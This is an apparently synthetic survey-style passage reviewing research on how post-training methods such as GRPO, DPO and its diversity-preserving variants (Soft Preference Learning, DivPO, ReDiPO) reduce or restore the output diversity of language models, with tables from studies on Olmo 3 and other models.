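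Song and colleagues tracked the loss of diversity throughout training, rather than comparing only the first and last models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on two sets of mathematics questions, one of 7,500 easier questions and one of 3,840 of medium difficulty. In each pass through the data, each model attempted every question 16 times. They counted the questions the model had solved at least once so far and compared this total with the number the starting model solved in the same number of attempts.

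Reinforcement learning was ahead at first because it quickly raised the probability of answers the model could already find, but it then slowed and eventually fell behind. Given the same number of attempts, the model in training had solved fewer of its training questions than the unchanged starting model, so poor generalisation to new test questions cannot explain the whole loss.

Variety also fell on questions that the model had never solved. This is surprising because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all receive a reward of 0, so the reward produces no update. Only the KL penalty then acts directly on that question, and it pulls the model back towards its starting point. If each question had its own parameters, the model would go on answering unsolved questions as it did before training.

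The number of different answers to unsolved questions still fell below the starting model's level. Song and colleagues infer that the model's answers became less varied on the questions it had solved, and that this loss of diversity spread to the unsolved questions through the shared parameters. They call this the transfer of diversity degradation. The calculations of optimal policies do not capture this effect because they treat each prompt separately.

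The starting model and the model in training can leave different questions unsolved. If one model's unsolved questions include more that have few plausible answers, that model's count of different answers will be lower for that reason alone. Comparing the models only on questions that neither had solved would remove this problem.

Song and colleagues' runs are also relevant to the dispute over reverse KL. GRPO's stated objective contains a reverse KL penalty, but they point out that the usual way of estimating it produces the gradient of a forward KL from the starting model. Diversity still fell in their runs, so adding a forward KL penalty to the reward was not enough to prevent the loss at the strength they used. This fits GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that such a penalty does not turn training into forward-KL matching of a target.

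To encourage exploration, Song and colleagues added a bonus for final answers that a model had rarely given to a question. The bonus is 1 for a new answer and shrinks with the square root of the number of times the answer has appeared. The models then solved more training questions, but their results on new questions did not improve consistently. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus led the models to revisit answers already known to be wrong. They got better results on new questions when they also penalised answers that had appeared too often.

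These experiments isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on a given starting model, but they do not compare it with SFT on the same questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had also already undergone instruction training, so its starting diversity was not that of a pretrained model. A direct comparison would train the same starting model on the same questions, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning, then measure pass@k at equal pass@1.

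## Measurements on released models

Controlled experiments test a method in a short training run on one or two tasks. Released models have gone through much longer pipelines, so measurements on them show how much variety is left in the models people use. These measurements are weaker evidence about causes, because developers tend to change the training method, data and answer format at the same time.

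### Olmo 3 after each stage of training

The developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after every stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these seven-billion-parameter checkpoints to find which stage of training reduces output diversity. Their 15 tasks included summarisation, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions about values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and measured their diversity with EAD, Sentence-BERT distance, the NLI score and the Vendi score.

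The checkpoints belong to three lines that start from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which they learned from about 2.3 million examples generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT examples came from more sources, including several OpenAI models. Both lines continue with DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

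The table shows how much each stage raised or lowered Sentence-BERT distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks. It covers only final answers because Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before scoring.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
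| RL-Zero (average of six models) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The finished Think and Instruct models lost variety of meaning. The average distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Variety of wording, measured by EAD, stayed level or rose on many tasks. In story writing, Think's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The low temperature explains little of the loss, because sampling the base model at 0.6 instead of its recommended 1.0 reduced its distance by only 11%.

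The figure of −38 for Instruct's SFT stage is relative to the base model, but the developers trained the Instruct SFT model from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. The second round of SFT therefore increased variety, from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Nobody knows how training the base model directly on the Instruct data would have affected its variety.

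Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the training data largely determines where in the pipeline diversity is lost. This is plausible and agrees with their controlled experiments, in which SFT on summaries by a single larger model removed most of the diversity. But they did not themselves vary the training data in the Olmo study. The two Olmo lines also differ in their starting point, preference pairs and use of reasoning, any of which could contribute. All the checkpoints come from one model family at one size.

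The same caution applies to DPO, which removed 23% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line and 4% in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model was already so narrow that its preferred and rejected answers were very similar, which left DPO little to change. Testing this would require training both lines on the same preference pairs. These figures are averages, and the effect differs greatly between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased the Instruct model's variety by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

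RL-Zero kept the most variety, but most of its models had changed little from the base model. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's about half the time. One code model, which the developers trained for longer, is an exception. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, its success rate rose from 2% to 67%, and the distance between its programs rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model greatly without reducing its overall diversity score, at least on one task.

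Some of the largest losses of variety were on questions about values and facts. Think lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, a dataset of conversations that include contested subjects, and 79% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Instruct lost 78% on PRISM and 67% on TruthfulQA. Losses were just as large on XSum, a set of news summaries, but some convergence is desirable in summaries.

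A smaller distance on PRISM does not prove that the models express fewer opinions. Think's NLI score there was 1.04, and Instruct's was 0.95. Think's answers therefore still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions came from different points of view or from incoherence, and they could not identify which views had become rarer.

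### Answers without reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think models give similar answers because they reason first. They started each response with an empty reasoning section so that the model would answer at once. They report that variety did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss of variety is in the model's weights and not in the answer format. First-attempt accuracy fell from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 88% to 56% on HumanEval.

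Their measurements support this for mathematics and programming. On algebra problems the distance stayed at 0.06, and on HumanEval it fell from 0.12 to 0.06. The table shows a different result for summarisation. Win rates are against reference summaries.

| Source of texts | Distance, base model | Distance, with reasoning | Distance, without | Win rate, with reasoning | Win rate, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
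| TL;DR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 96% | 74% |

Without reasoning, most of the lost distance returned for TL;DR and for CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the regained variety is probably mistakes. Still, the general claim that the answer format makes no difference is too strong.

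### Story writing in earlier OLMo models

OLMo and OLMo 2, two earlier generations of the same family, lost variety at a different stage. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) took 53 story ideas from a Reddit forum for writers, each with at least 50 human stories, and generated 50 stories per idea with these models at temperature 1. Base models often fail to produce a story, so each generated story began with the first 20 tokens of a human one.

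The study measured coverage of the human stories with a score called recall. Each generated story is a point in an embedding space, surrounded by a sphere that extends to its third-nearest neighbour. Recall is the share of human stories that fall inside at least one sphere. Precision is the share of generated stories that fall inside the equivalent spheres around human stories.

SFT reduced variety, but recall and MAUVE, a combined measure of quality and variety, fell most steeply at the DPO stage. The final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had little effect. In Olmo 3, by contrast, SFT removed 56% of the variety in the Think model's stories and 49% in the Instruct model's, while DPO removed only 6% and 9%. The story ideas in that study came from the same forum.

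Part of this disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Peeperkorn and colleagues calculated recall on all 53 story ideas together, whereas the Olmo 3 study used Sentence-BERT distance to compare stories written for the same idea. The SFT data also changed between generations. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that the stage that narrowed output diversity in one pipeline, whether SFT or DPO, will be the one that narrows it in the next.

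The same finished models wrote less varied stories when replying to a chat message than when continuing plain text. This held for all five model families that Peeperkorn and colleagues tested, including Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Comparing a base model on plain text with a finished model in a chat therefore measures the effect of the chat format along with that of training.

Peeperkorn and colleagues recovered some of the lost variety by using the base model during generation. Their method, conformative decoding, first keeps only the next tokens that are plausible under the finished model, then averages the two models' log-probabilities for those tokens. Stories generated from a single idea became more varied for every model family except Llama 3.1, and precision did not fall. The gains were modest, and the method requires running both models at once.

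### Comparisons with people

A base model is a convenient standard of comparison, but it may itself vary less than people do. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared ten models of seven billion parameters with human volunteers. Their measure separates variation between people from variation within each person. In an earlier study, people chose the colour they most associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and later chose again. For each word and person, the score is

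$$\frac{|\Delta E_{\mathrm{internal}} - \Delta E_{\mathrm{population}}|}{\sqrt 2}$$

where ΔE is the perceived difference between two colours. The internal value compares one person's two choices, and the population value compares the choices of different people. If a person's own choices differ by 20 units and different people's choices differ by 42, the score is 15.6. The human average over 199 words was 15.8.

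A model that draws every answer from one distribution scores close to zero, however random that distribution is, because two answers from the same simulated person differ as much as answers from two different people. Raising the temperature adds noise but does not create stable individuals. Murthy and colleagues therefore also tried to simulate 150 people by varying the prompt, in some cases describing a person's age, home and job. Changing the prompt raised the score more than changing the temperature did, but no model came near the human average. Adding unrelated or scrambled text to the prompt raised the score more than describing a person did.

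Preference-trained models scored about 0.5 lower than their partners on average. The loss was statistically significant but equals only 3% of the human score, so most of the gap between models and people existed before this training. In a second test, models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training reduced it by 0.08 on average, and a few models without this training reached the human level.

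This evidence is useful because most of the pairs compare a preference-trained model with an instruction-tuned one instead of a base model, so the loss of diversity is in addition to any caused by SFT. Few pairs were usable, though. Murthy and colleagues excluded two of the models without preference training from the colour test because so many of their answers were invalid, and the Gemma pair showed the opposite effect at higher temperatures. In four of the five pairs, the preferences came from AI models rather than people.

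West and Potts (2025) report that base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity. Randomness is a good test of output diversity because variety is part of a correct response.

### Similarity between different companies' models

If one model repeats itself, switching to another helps only if the models differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. For 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, they sampled 50 responses to each from 25 models. They report the cosine similarity between embeddings of the responses, so higher values mean less variety.

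Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success.

Jiang and colleagues compare these scores with an average of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses, most of which answer different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two sensible answers to one request will exceed that average, since they share a subject and a format. Using responses from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models, they measured the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor that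 compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72.

This weakens the evidence considerably, because an average similarity of 0.71 between two models is about what two different ideas would produce. It does not remove the effect, since 61% of Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, compared with 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs. A more cautious version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

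Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the responses from the 43 models and in 81% of those from 15 newer ones. They dispute the original description of the answers as two clusters, rivers and weavers, because weaving appeared in only 3% of the 43 models' responses. They did confirm, however, that one idea dominates across companies.

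Whether this is narrower than human writing remains unknown. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might concentrate on that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

These comparisons also do not show that preference training makes different companies' models alike, since Jiang and colleagues did not compare the models with their base versions. They mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes. They also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models agreed less with the average rating among responses of similar quality. This weakness could contribute to the similarity between models, since accidental differences in reward can narrow the optimal policy. But part of the drop in agreement is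 statistical, because a narrower range of quality lowers a correlation even if the errors stay the same size.

Rewording the prompt can reduce the concentration. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The strongest ones reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and more of the responses could not be classified.

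### Whether the lost answers were bad ones

Diversity scores ignore quality, so a base model's broken sentences and wrong answers raise them. If further training removed only these outputs, the scores would fall but users would lose nothing. Shypula, Li and colleagues therefore measured "effective semantic diversity", the variety among acceptable outputs, in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025).

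The test used 108 programming problems with the goal removed, leaving only a description of the input, so a program could do anything sensible with that input. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as different in meaning if their results differed on any test input. The score was the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

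Suppose a base model writes eight valid programs, all different, and a preference-trained model writes 28, of which 14 are different. The base model scores 0.25. The preference-trained model repeats itself more but scores 0.44 because it writes more distinct valid programs.

Shypula and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 2.5 standard deviations higher than SFT models on effective diversity. DPO's advantage over SFT was smaller and not statistically significant. Among valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the SFT models, but they also produced more valid programs overall, which more than offset the loss of variety.

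They also adopted a score that compares pairs of programs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. If all the working programs were identical, raising their share from 10% to 50% would raise this score from 0.18 to 0.50 without adding any variety. Some of the measured gain may therefore come only from a larger share of working programs.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) also object, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, that an aligned model can combine in one response what a base model spreads over several. Such a model gets a low diversity score even though no view is missing, like the hypothetical town adviser that always presents the cases for both roads and a library.

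Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the loss of diversity in Olmo 3 came from removing errors. On six tasks with automatic checks, they compared the distance between all 16 answers with the distance between the correct ones. If training only removes errors, the correct answers should stay as varied as before. The table shows this comparison for the base and finished Instruct models. The last column is the fall in distance among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

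| Task | All answers, base | All answers, Instruct | Correct answers, base | Correct answers, Instruct | Share of loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
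| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

In their text, Karouzos and colleagues put the share of genuine narrowing at 83% on IFEval, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The MBPP figure does not match their measurements, which give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. Since 38% is 100% minus 62%, they may have mistakenly reported the share due to removed errors.

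The comparison is poor on HumanEval, the programming benchmark where the objection looks strongest. The base model solved only 14% of the problems in 16 attempts, so its correct programs come from a few problems, probably the easiest, while Instruct's cover nearly all of them. Parts of HumanEval also appear in the training data, and a model that has memorised a solution will repeat it. MBPP allows a fairer test because both models solved just over half of the problems in 16 attempts. Most of the loss of diversity there occurred among correct programs, which also became more alike in structure. Instruct still solved about as many problems, so the loss did little harm to someone who needs one working program, though it would matter more to someone collecting varied programs as training data.

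**Mathematics.** More than half of the lost diversity was among correct solutions, so the objection is only partly right. With majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, the base model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56% to 80%. Think gained almost nothing from voting because its answers were nearly identical, but it was already right 93% of the time. Variety helps when accuracy is equal. An RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning both solved about 49% of the algebra problems on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think without reasoning.

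On IFEval, which tests instruction following, 91% of the loss in diversity remained after Karouzos and colleagues removed the answers that failed. But IFEval checks only verifiable constraints, mainly on format. A rambling answer can pass, so the base model's passing answers may still include many bad ones. The 91% is therefore an upper estimate of the share of the loss that was useful variety.

Much of the loss of variety in summaries came with large gains in quality. During DPO, Instruct's distance on CNN and Daily Mail articles fell from 0.22 to 0.08, while its win rate against reference summaries rose from 20% to 95%. But better summaries do not always require losing so much variety. After SFT, Instruct kept 76% of the base model's variety on TL;DR posts and won 72% of its comparisons, whereas Think kept 47% and won only 32%.

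**Stories.** Story quality can't be checked automatically, so whether preference-trained models count as more diverse than SFT models depends on how much weight quality gets. Shypula and colleagues multiplied the difference between two stories by a language model's quality score for each. Preference-trained models scored higher than SFT models on this measure, although their stories were more alike before the adjustment. For example, a pair with a difference of 0.3 and quality scores of 0.9 scores 0.24, while a pair with a difference of 0.6 and quality scores of 0.6 scores 0.22.

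The fall in recall that Peeperkorn and colleagues found is harder to explain as the removal of bad stories, because recall counts how many human stories the model's output covers. Removing nonsense should leave that count about the same. It could still lower recall, since scattered nonsense has distant neighbours and therefore large spheres, which can cover human stories by accident. Even so, the fall in recall suggests that the finished models no longer write some kinds of story that people do.

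A colour association or a choice of random number cannot be wrong, so the narrowing that Murthy and colleagues, and West and Potts, found is a loss of variety rather than a removal of errors. TruthfulQA questions do have true answers, but the loss there did not come from removing errors either. First-attempt accuracy was 10% for the base model and 9% for Think, while the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 29% for the base model to 19% for Think.

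PRISM is the hardest case to decide. A judge model preferred Think's and Instruct's answers to the base model's more than 90% of the time, so many of the lost answers were probably poor, though such a judge cannot detect a missing point of view. Lake and colleagues' explanation is also possible, because a long answer can present several positions. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to list the positions in each answer and check whether single answers from the finished model contain the positions that the base model spread across many answers.

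## Trials of DPO variants designed to keep diversity

Ordinary DPO kept no more variety than PPO in controlled experiments. Researchers have tried to preserve more variety by changing DPO's loss or the preference pairs it learns from. Most trials change only one of these, so readers can judge each approach separately.

### Soft Preference Learning in chat

Soft Preference Learning changes the DPO loss to weight the policy's entropy (α) separately from its closeness to the reference model (β). An α/β ratio of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and higher ratios favour variety. Slocum and colleagues tested the method on chat, mathematics, calibration and political opinions. For chat, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the HH-RLHF comparisons, with β fixed at 0.1 and ratios from 1 to 11.

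Raising the sampling temperature already gives more variety from an ordinary DPO model, so the new loss has to do better. Slocum and colleagues sampled from the DPO model at temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They also combined higher temperatures with three rules that discard unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling kept the 180 most probable tokens, top-p kept the smallest set with a total probability of 90%, and min-p kept every token at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one.

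They then plotted quality against diversity in nine charts, one for each pairing of three quality measures with three diversity measures. The quality measures were the win rate against GPT-4 on 500 chat requests, the score from a separate reward model, and the probability the reference model assigned to the responses. The diversity measures were the distance between embeddings and a language model's ratings of how far the responses disagreed and how far they differed in content. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine charts. It beat every sampling rule on six, and min-p was a competitive alternative.

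In their example stories, the DPO model kept writing about "Dr. Amelia" when asked for two sentences about a doctor and a relative. At a temperature of 1.4, its stories varied more, but some turned into broken words and fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning with a ratio of 2 made the stories about as varied, with far less garbled text.

Errors accumulate when the temperature is applied to each token separately. If each of 200 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, 18% of responses contain at least one nonsense token. If the chance rises to 1%, 87% of responses do. A loss defined on whole responses can spread probability over sensible texts while keeping garbled ones rare.

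The chat trial kept β at 0.1 throughout, so Slocum and colleagues never compared a ratio of 2 (α = 0.2, β = 0.1) with ordinary DPO at β = 0.2. This comparison matters because the optimal policies for both settings raise human preferences to the power 5 and differ only in how closely they follow the reference model. The trial is therefore good evidence that the new loss beats a higher sampling temperature, but not that it beats a larger β.

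Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same loss, mainly to make a model less varied. They trained Mistral-7B with ratios from 0.8 to 1.2. The share of distinct two-token sequences rose steadily with the ratio, from 0.57 to 0.69, with ordinary DPO at 0.63. Accuracy on the programming problems of HumanEval peaked at 30.7% with a ratio of 0.95, compared with 28.8% for DPO. The ratio can therefore raise or lower variety, but someone who wants only one answer may be better off with slightly less variety than DPO gives.

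### Soft Preference Learning in mathematics

Extra variety should be more useful to someone who can check many answers. To test this, Slocum and colleagues trained an SFT Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, then sampled 128 answers to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH, a harder set. They called a GSM8K problem hard if Mistral-7B-Instruct needed more than 64 attempts to solve it, and easy if it needed four or fewer. MATH has its own difficulty levels. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts.

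| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, ratio 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, easy | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH, easy | 92.8 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 86.1 |

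On hard GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning solved almost 10 percentage points more than ordinary DPO, and needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved in 128. Part of the reason is that between 30% and 40% of DPO's 128 solutions duplicated an earlier one. Soft Preference Learning produced 17% more unique solutions than DPO on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

Raising the temperature of ordinary DPO slightly achieves much of the same gain, leaving Soft Preference Learning ahead by 4 points on hard GSM8K problems and 1 point on hard MATH problems. These leads amount to few problems; if a third of the 200 GSM8K problems were hard, 4 points would be about three problems. The best ratio also differed between the two datasets, and a ratio of 1.2 did worse than ordinary DPO on hard GSM8K problems. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling to both methods, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems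 and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems.

DPO did better on medium problems and, with few attempts, on easy ones. With a single attempt, it solved 34% of the easy GSM8K problems, compared with 24% for Soft Preference Learning at a ratio of 1.1. Someone who doesn't know in advance which problems are hard would therefore gain much less than 10 points overall from Soft Preference Learning, and might do worse than with DPO.

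Even on the hard GSM8K problems, the average success rate per attempt fell from 1.43% to 1.24%. Pass@k can still rise because, for a given average, it is higher when a model's successes are spread more evenly over problems. Slocum and colleagues instead attribute the gain to greater variance in success rates between problems, which would lower pass@k for a given average.

### Why the best settings fall short of proportional representation

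Proportional representation requires α = 1, which is an α/β ratio of 10 when β is 0.1. The chat trial went slightly above that ratio. Most responses remained intelligible, but their quality fell, and Slocum and colleagues got better results with lower values.

They suggest that noise in the HH-RLHF labels is one reason, because proportional representation would reproduce the raters' mistakes. Weaker regularisation towards the reference model probably contributes too.

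The settings that worked best in mathematics correspond to an α of 0.11 or 0.12, which is far from proportional. For an 80% to 20% preference and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the optimal odds are a million to one under DPO and still about 300,000 to one at α = 0.11. At α = 0.2, the setting used for the doctor stories, they are about 1,000 to one. The trials therefore support a modest flattening of the distribution, a much weaker change than the one used to justify the method in theory.

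### Other divergences in the DPO loss

An earlier change to the loss came from Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*. Their method, f-DPO, replaces the reverse KL penalty behind DPO with another *f*-divergence. If *u* is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, the margin between a preferred and a rejected response becomes

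$$\beta f'(u_w) - \beta f'(u_l)$$

where *f*′ is the derivative of the function that defines the divergence. For reverse KL, *f*′(*u*) is log *u* plus a constant, which gives ordinary DPO. For forward KL it is −1/*u*. The method works for divergences whose derivative is undefined at zero, because then the unknown normalising constant cancels as it does in DPO.

The choice of divergence greatly affects how far training has to push a rejected response. Fitting a 95% preference requires a margin of about 3. With β = 0.1, ordinary DPO reaches that margin when the ratio *u* is about 10¹³ times as large for the preferred response as for the rejected one. Under forward KL with the same β, if the preferred response keeps its original probability, the rejected one only has to fall to about a thirtieth of its original probability.

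Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. The table shows how often each model identified the preferred response in a pair (guessing would score 50%) and two measures of how varied its wording was. Self-BLEU measures overlap between responses, so lower values mean more variety.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Distinct two-token sequences | Self-BLEU |
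|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.2% | 0.151 | 0.880 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 0.159 | 0.878 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 0.210 | 0.834 |

Forward KL increased the share of distinct sequences by 39%, but its accuracy was close to chance. That model may have stayed varied largely because it learned little from the preferences. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which lies between the two directions of KL, barely reduced accuracy but produced only 5% more distinct sequences. These results do not separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength.

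Slocum and colleagues later compared Soft Preference Learning with other methods, including f-DPO with seven divergences ranging from reverse to forward KL. They did not go beyond forward KL because the responses became incoherent. They plot the results as curves and give no separate numbers for f-DPO.

### Rare good responses against common bad ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss and β = 0.1 but changes how the preferred and rejected responses are chosen. Its method, DivPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. A threshold ρ defines a good set and a bad set. At ρ = 30%, for example, the good set contains every response whose score lies in the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores, and the bad set contains every response whose score lies in the bottom 30%. DivPO uses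 the rarest response in the good set as the preferred response and the most typical one in the bad set as the rejected response. Setting ρ = 0 gives the usual procedure, which pairs the best response with the worst.

Lanchantin and colleagues measured a response's rarity by the model's probability for it, the frequency of its words, or the judgement of a larger language model. They compared DivPO with DPO trained on best-against-worst pairs. Both methods started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so differences between the two come from the pairs.

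In one task, models had to list five words to use in a story with a given title. The table shows the average number of different words in 16 answers, out of a possible 80, and how often the reward model ArmoRM scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

| Training | Measure of rarity | Different words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.8 | |
| DPO | | 31.1 | 83.5% |
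| DivPO, ρ = 10% | Probability | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | Probability | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | Probability | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | Probability | 72.1 | 39.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | Language model | 42.3 | 71.7% |

For stories, DivPO at ρ = 30% increased diversity by 74.6% over DPO, but the win rate fell by 16 points, although Lanchantin and colleagues' headline result describes the win rates as similar. They report a 6.4% fall in the reward score. DPO had raised that score only from 0.118 to 0.176, so the fall reversed about a fifth of the improvement. At ρ = 10% the win rate was similar, and diversity increased by 10%. For any given quality score, DivPO was still more varied than DPO with a different β or the starting model at a different temperature.

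Full stories changed less. The trained models supplied only the five words, and the original Llama model wrote the stories around them. The number of different words was 4% higher than with DPO at ρ = 10% and 15% higher at ρ = 30%. At ρ = 30%, the quality score was slightly below the starting model's.

In another task, the model had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation and give them in a fixed format. Across 10,000 outputs, unique values made up 20% of the valid answers for DPO and 46% for DivPO. When the models generated new training pairs as they learned, DPO's share fell to 9%, while DivPO's reached 54% with the word-frequency measure. At least 97% of DivPO's outputs were still valid in each of these runs.

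DPO produced about 2,300 different first names and the starting model about 1,400. The starting model's 24% is not comparable with DPO's figure, because fewer than half of the starting model's outputs were valid and a smaller set contains fewer repeats. The 24% is therefore not evidence that DPO reduced variety.

Several of these tests measure nearly the same quantity that was used to select the training data. In the persona task, the frequency version selected rare names, cities and occupations, and the score counted unique ones. In the five-word task, the probability version favoured improbable responses, and one of the three diversity scores was the average improbability of the responses. The version that used a language model for selection gives more independent evidence. At ρ = 30%, it produced 36% more unique words than DPO, but its win rate was 12 points lower. The quality scores have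 the same weakness as the diversity scores, because ArmoRM, which produced them, also chose the training pairs for the story task.

*DIVE* (2025), a method for repeatedly training a model on its own solutions, also suggests that the choice of pairs affects diversity. In preliminary experiments, the variety of the examples selected for preference training significantly affected the variety of the trained model's outputs, while the variety of the whole pool did not. The method removes extreme outliers before selecting varied examples, on the hypothesis that these outliers are mostly poor solutions.

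### Bringing back answers from the base model

A pool sampled from a finished chat model may no longer contain many of the answers worth recovering. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, therefore take some of their candidates from the base model. Their method, ReDiPO, builds its training pairs in five steps:

1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the base model and 16 from its instruction-tuned version.
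2. Have the instruction-tuned model rewrite the base model's responses in its own style without changing the underlying answer.
3. Remove unsafe responses and those that score far below the instruction-tuned model's average on a reward model.
4. Pair responses with similar reward scores, and prefer the one that is less similar to its nearest neighbour among the candidates.
5. Keep the quarter of the pairs with the largest difference in this measure.

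Samuel and colleagues then trained the instruction-tuned model on these pairs with ordinary DPO, using about 5,500 open-ended prompts. They compared the result with two other models trained for the same number of steps, one with DPO on pairs chosen by reward and one with their own version of DivPO. They tested variety on NoveltyBench, a set of 100 prompts with many possible answers. Its score is the number of distinct answers among ten samples.

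| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO recovered between 55% and 72% of the difference in diversity between the instruction-tuned and base models. When asked to name a style of combat sport, the instruction-tuned Llama model answered boxing eight times out of ten and the DPO model every time. After ReDiPO, the model answered boxing four times and also named wrestling, karate, judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu. Telling the instruction-tuned models to give unusual answers helped much less, raising Qwen's score to 3.75 and Llama's to 5.21.

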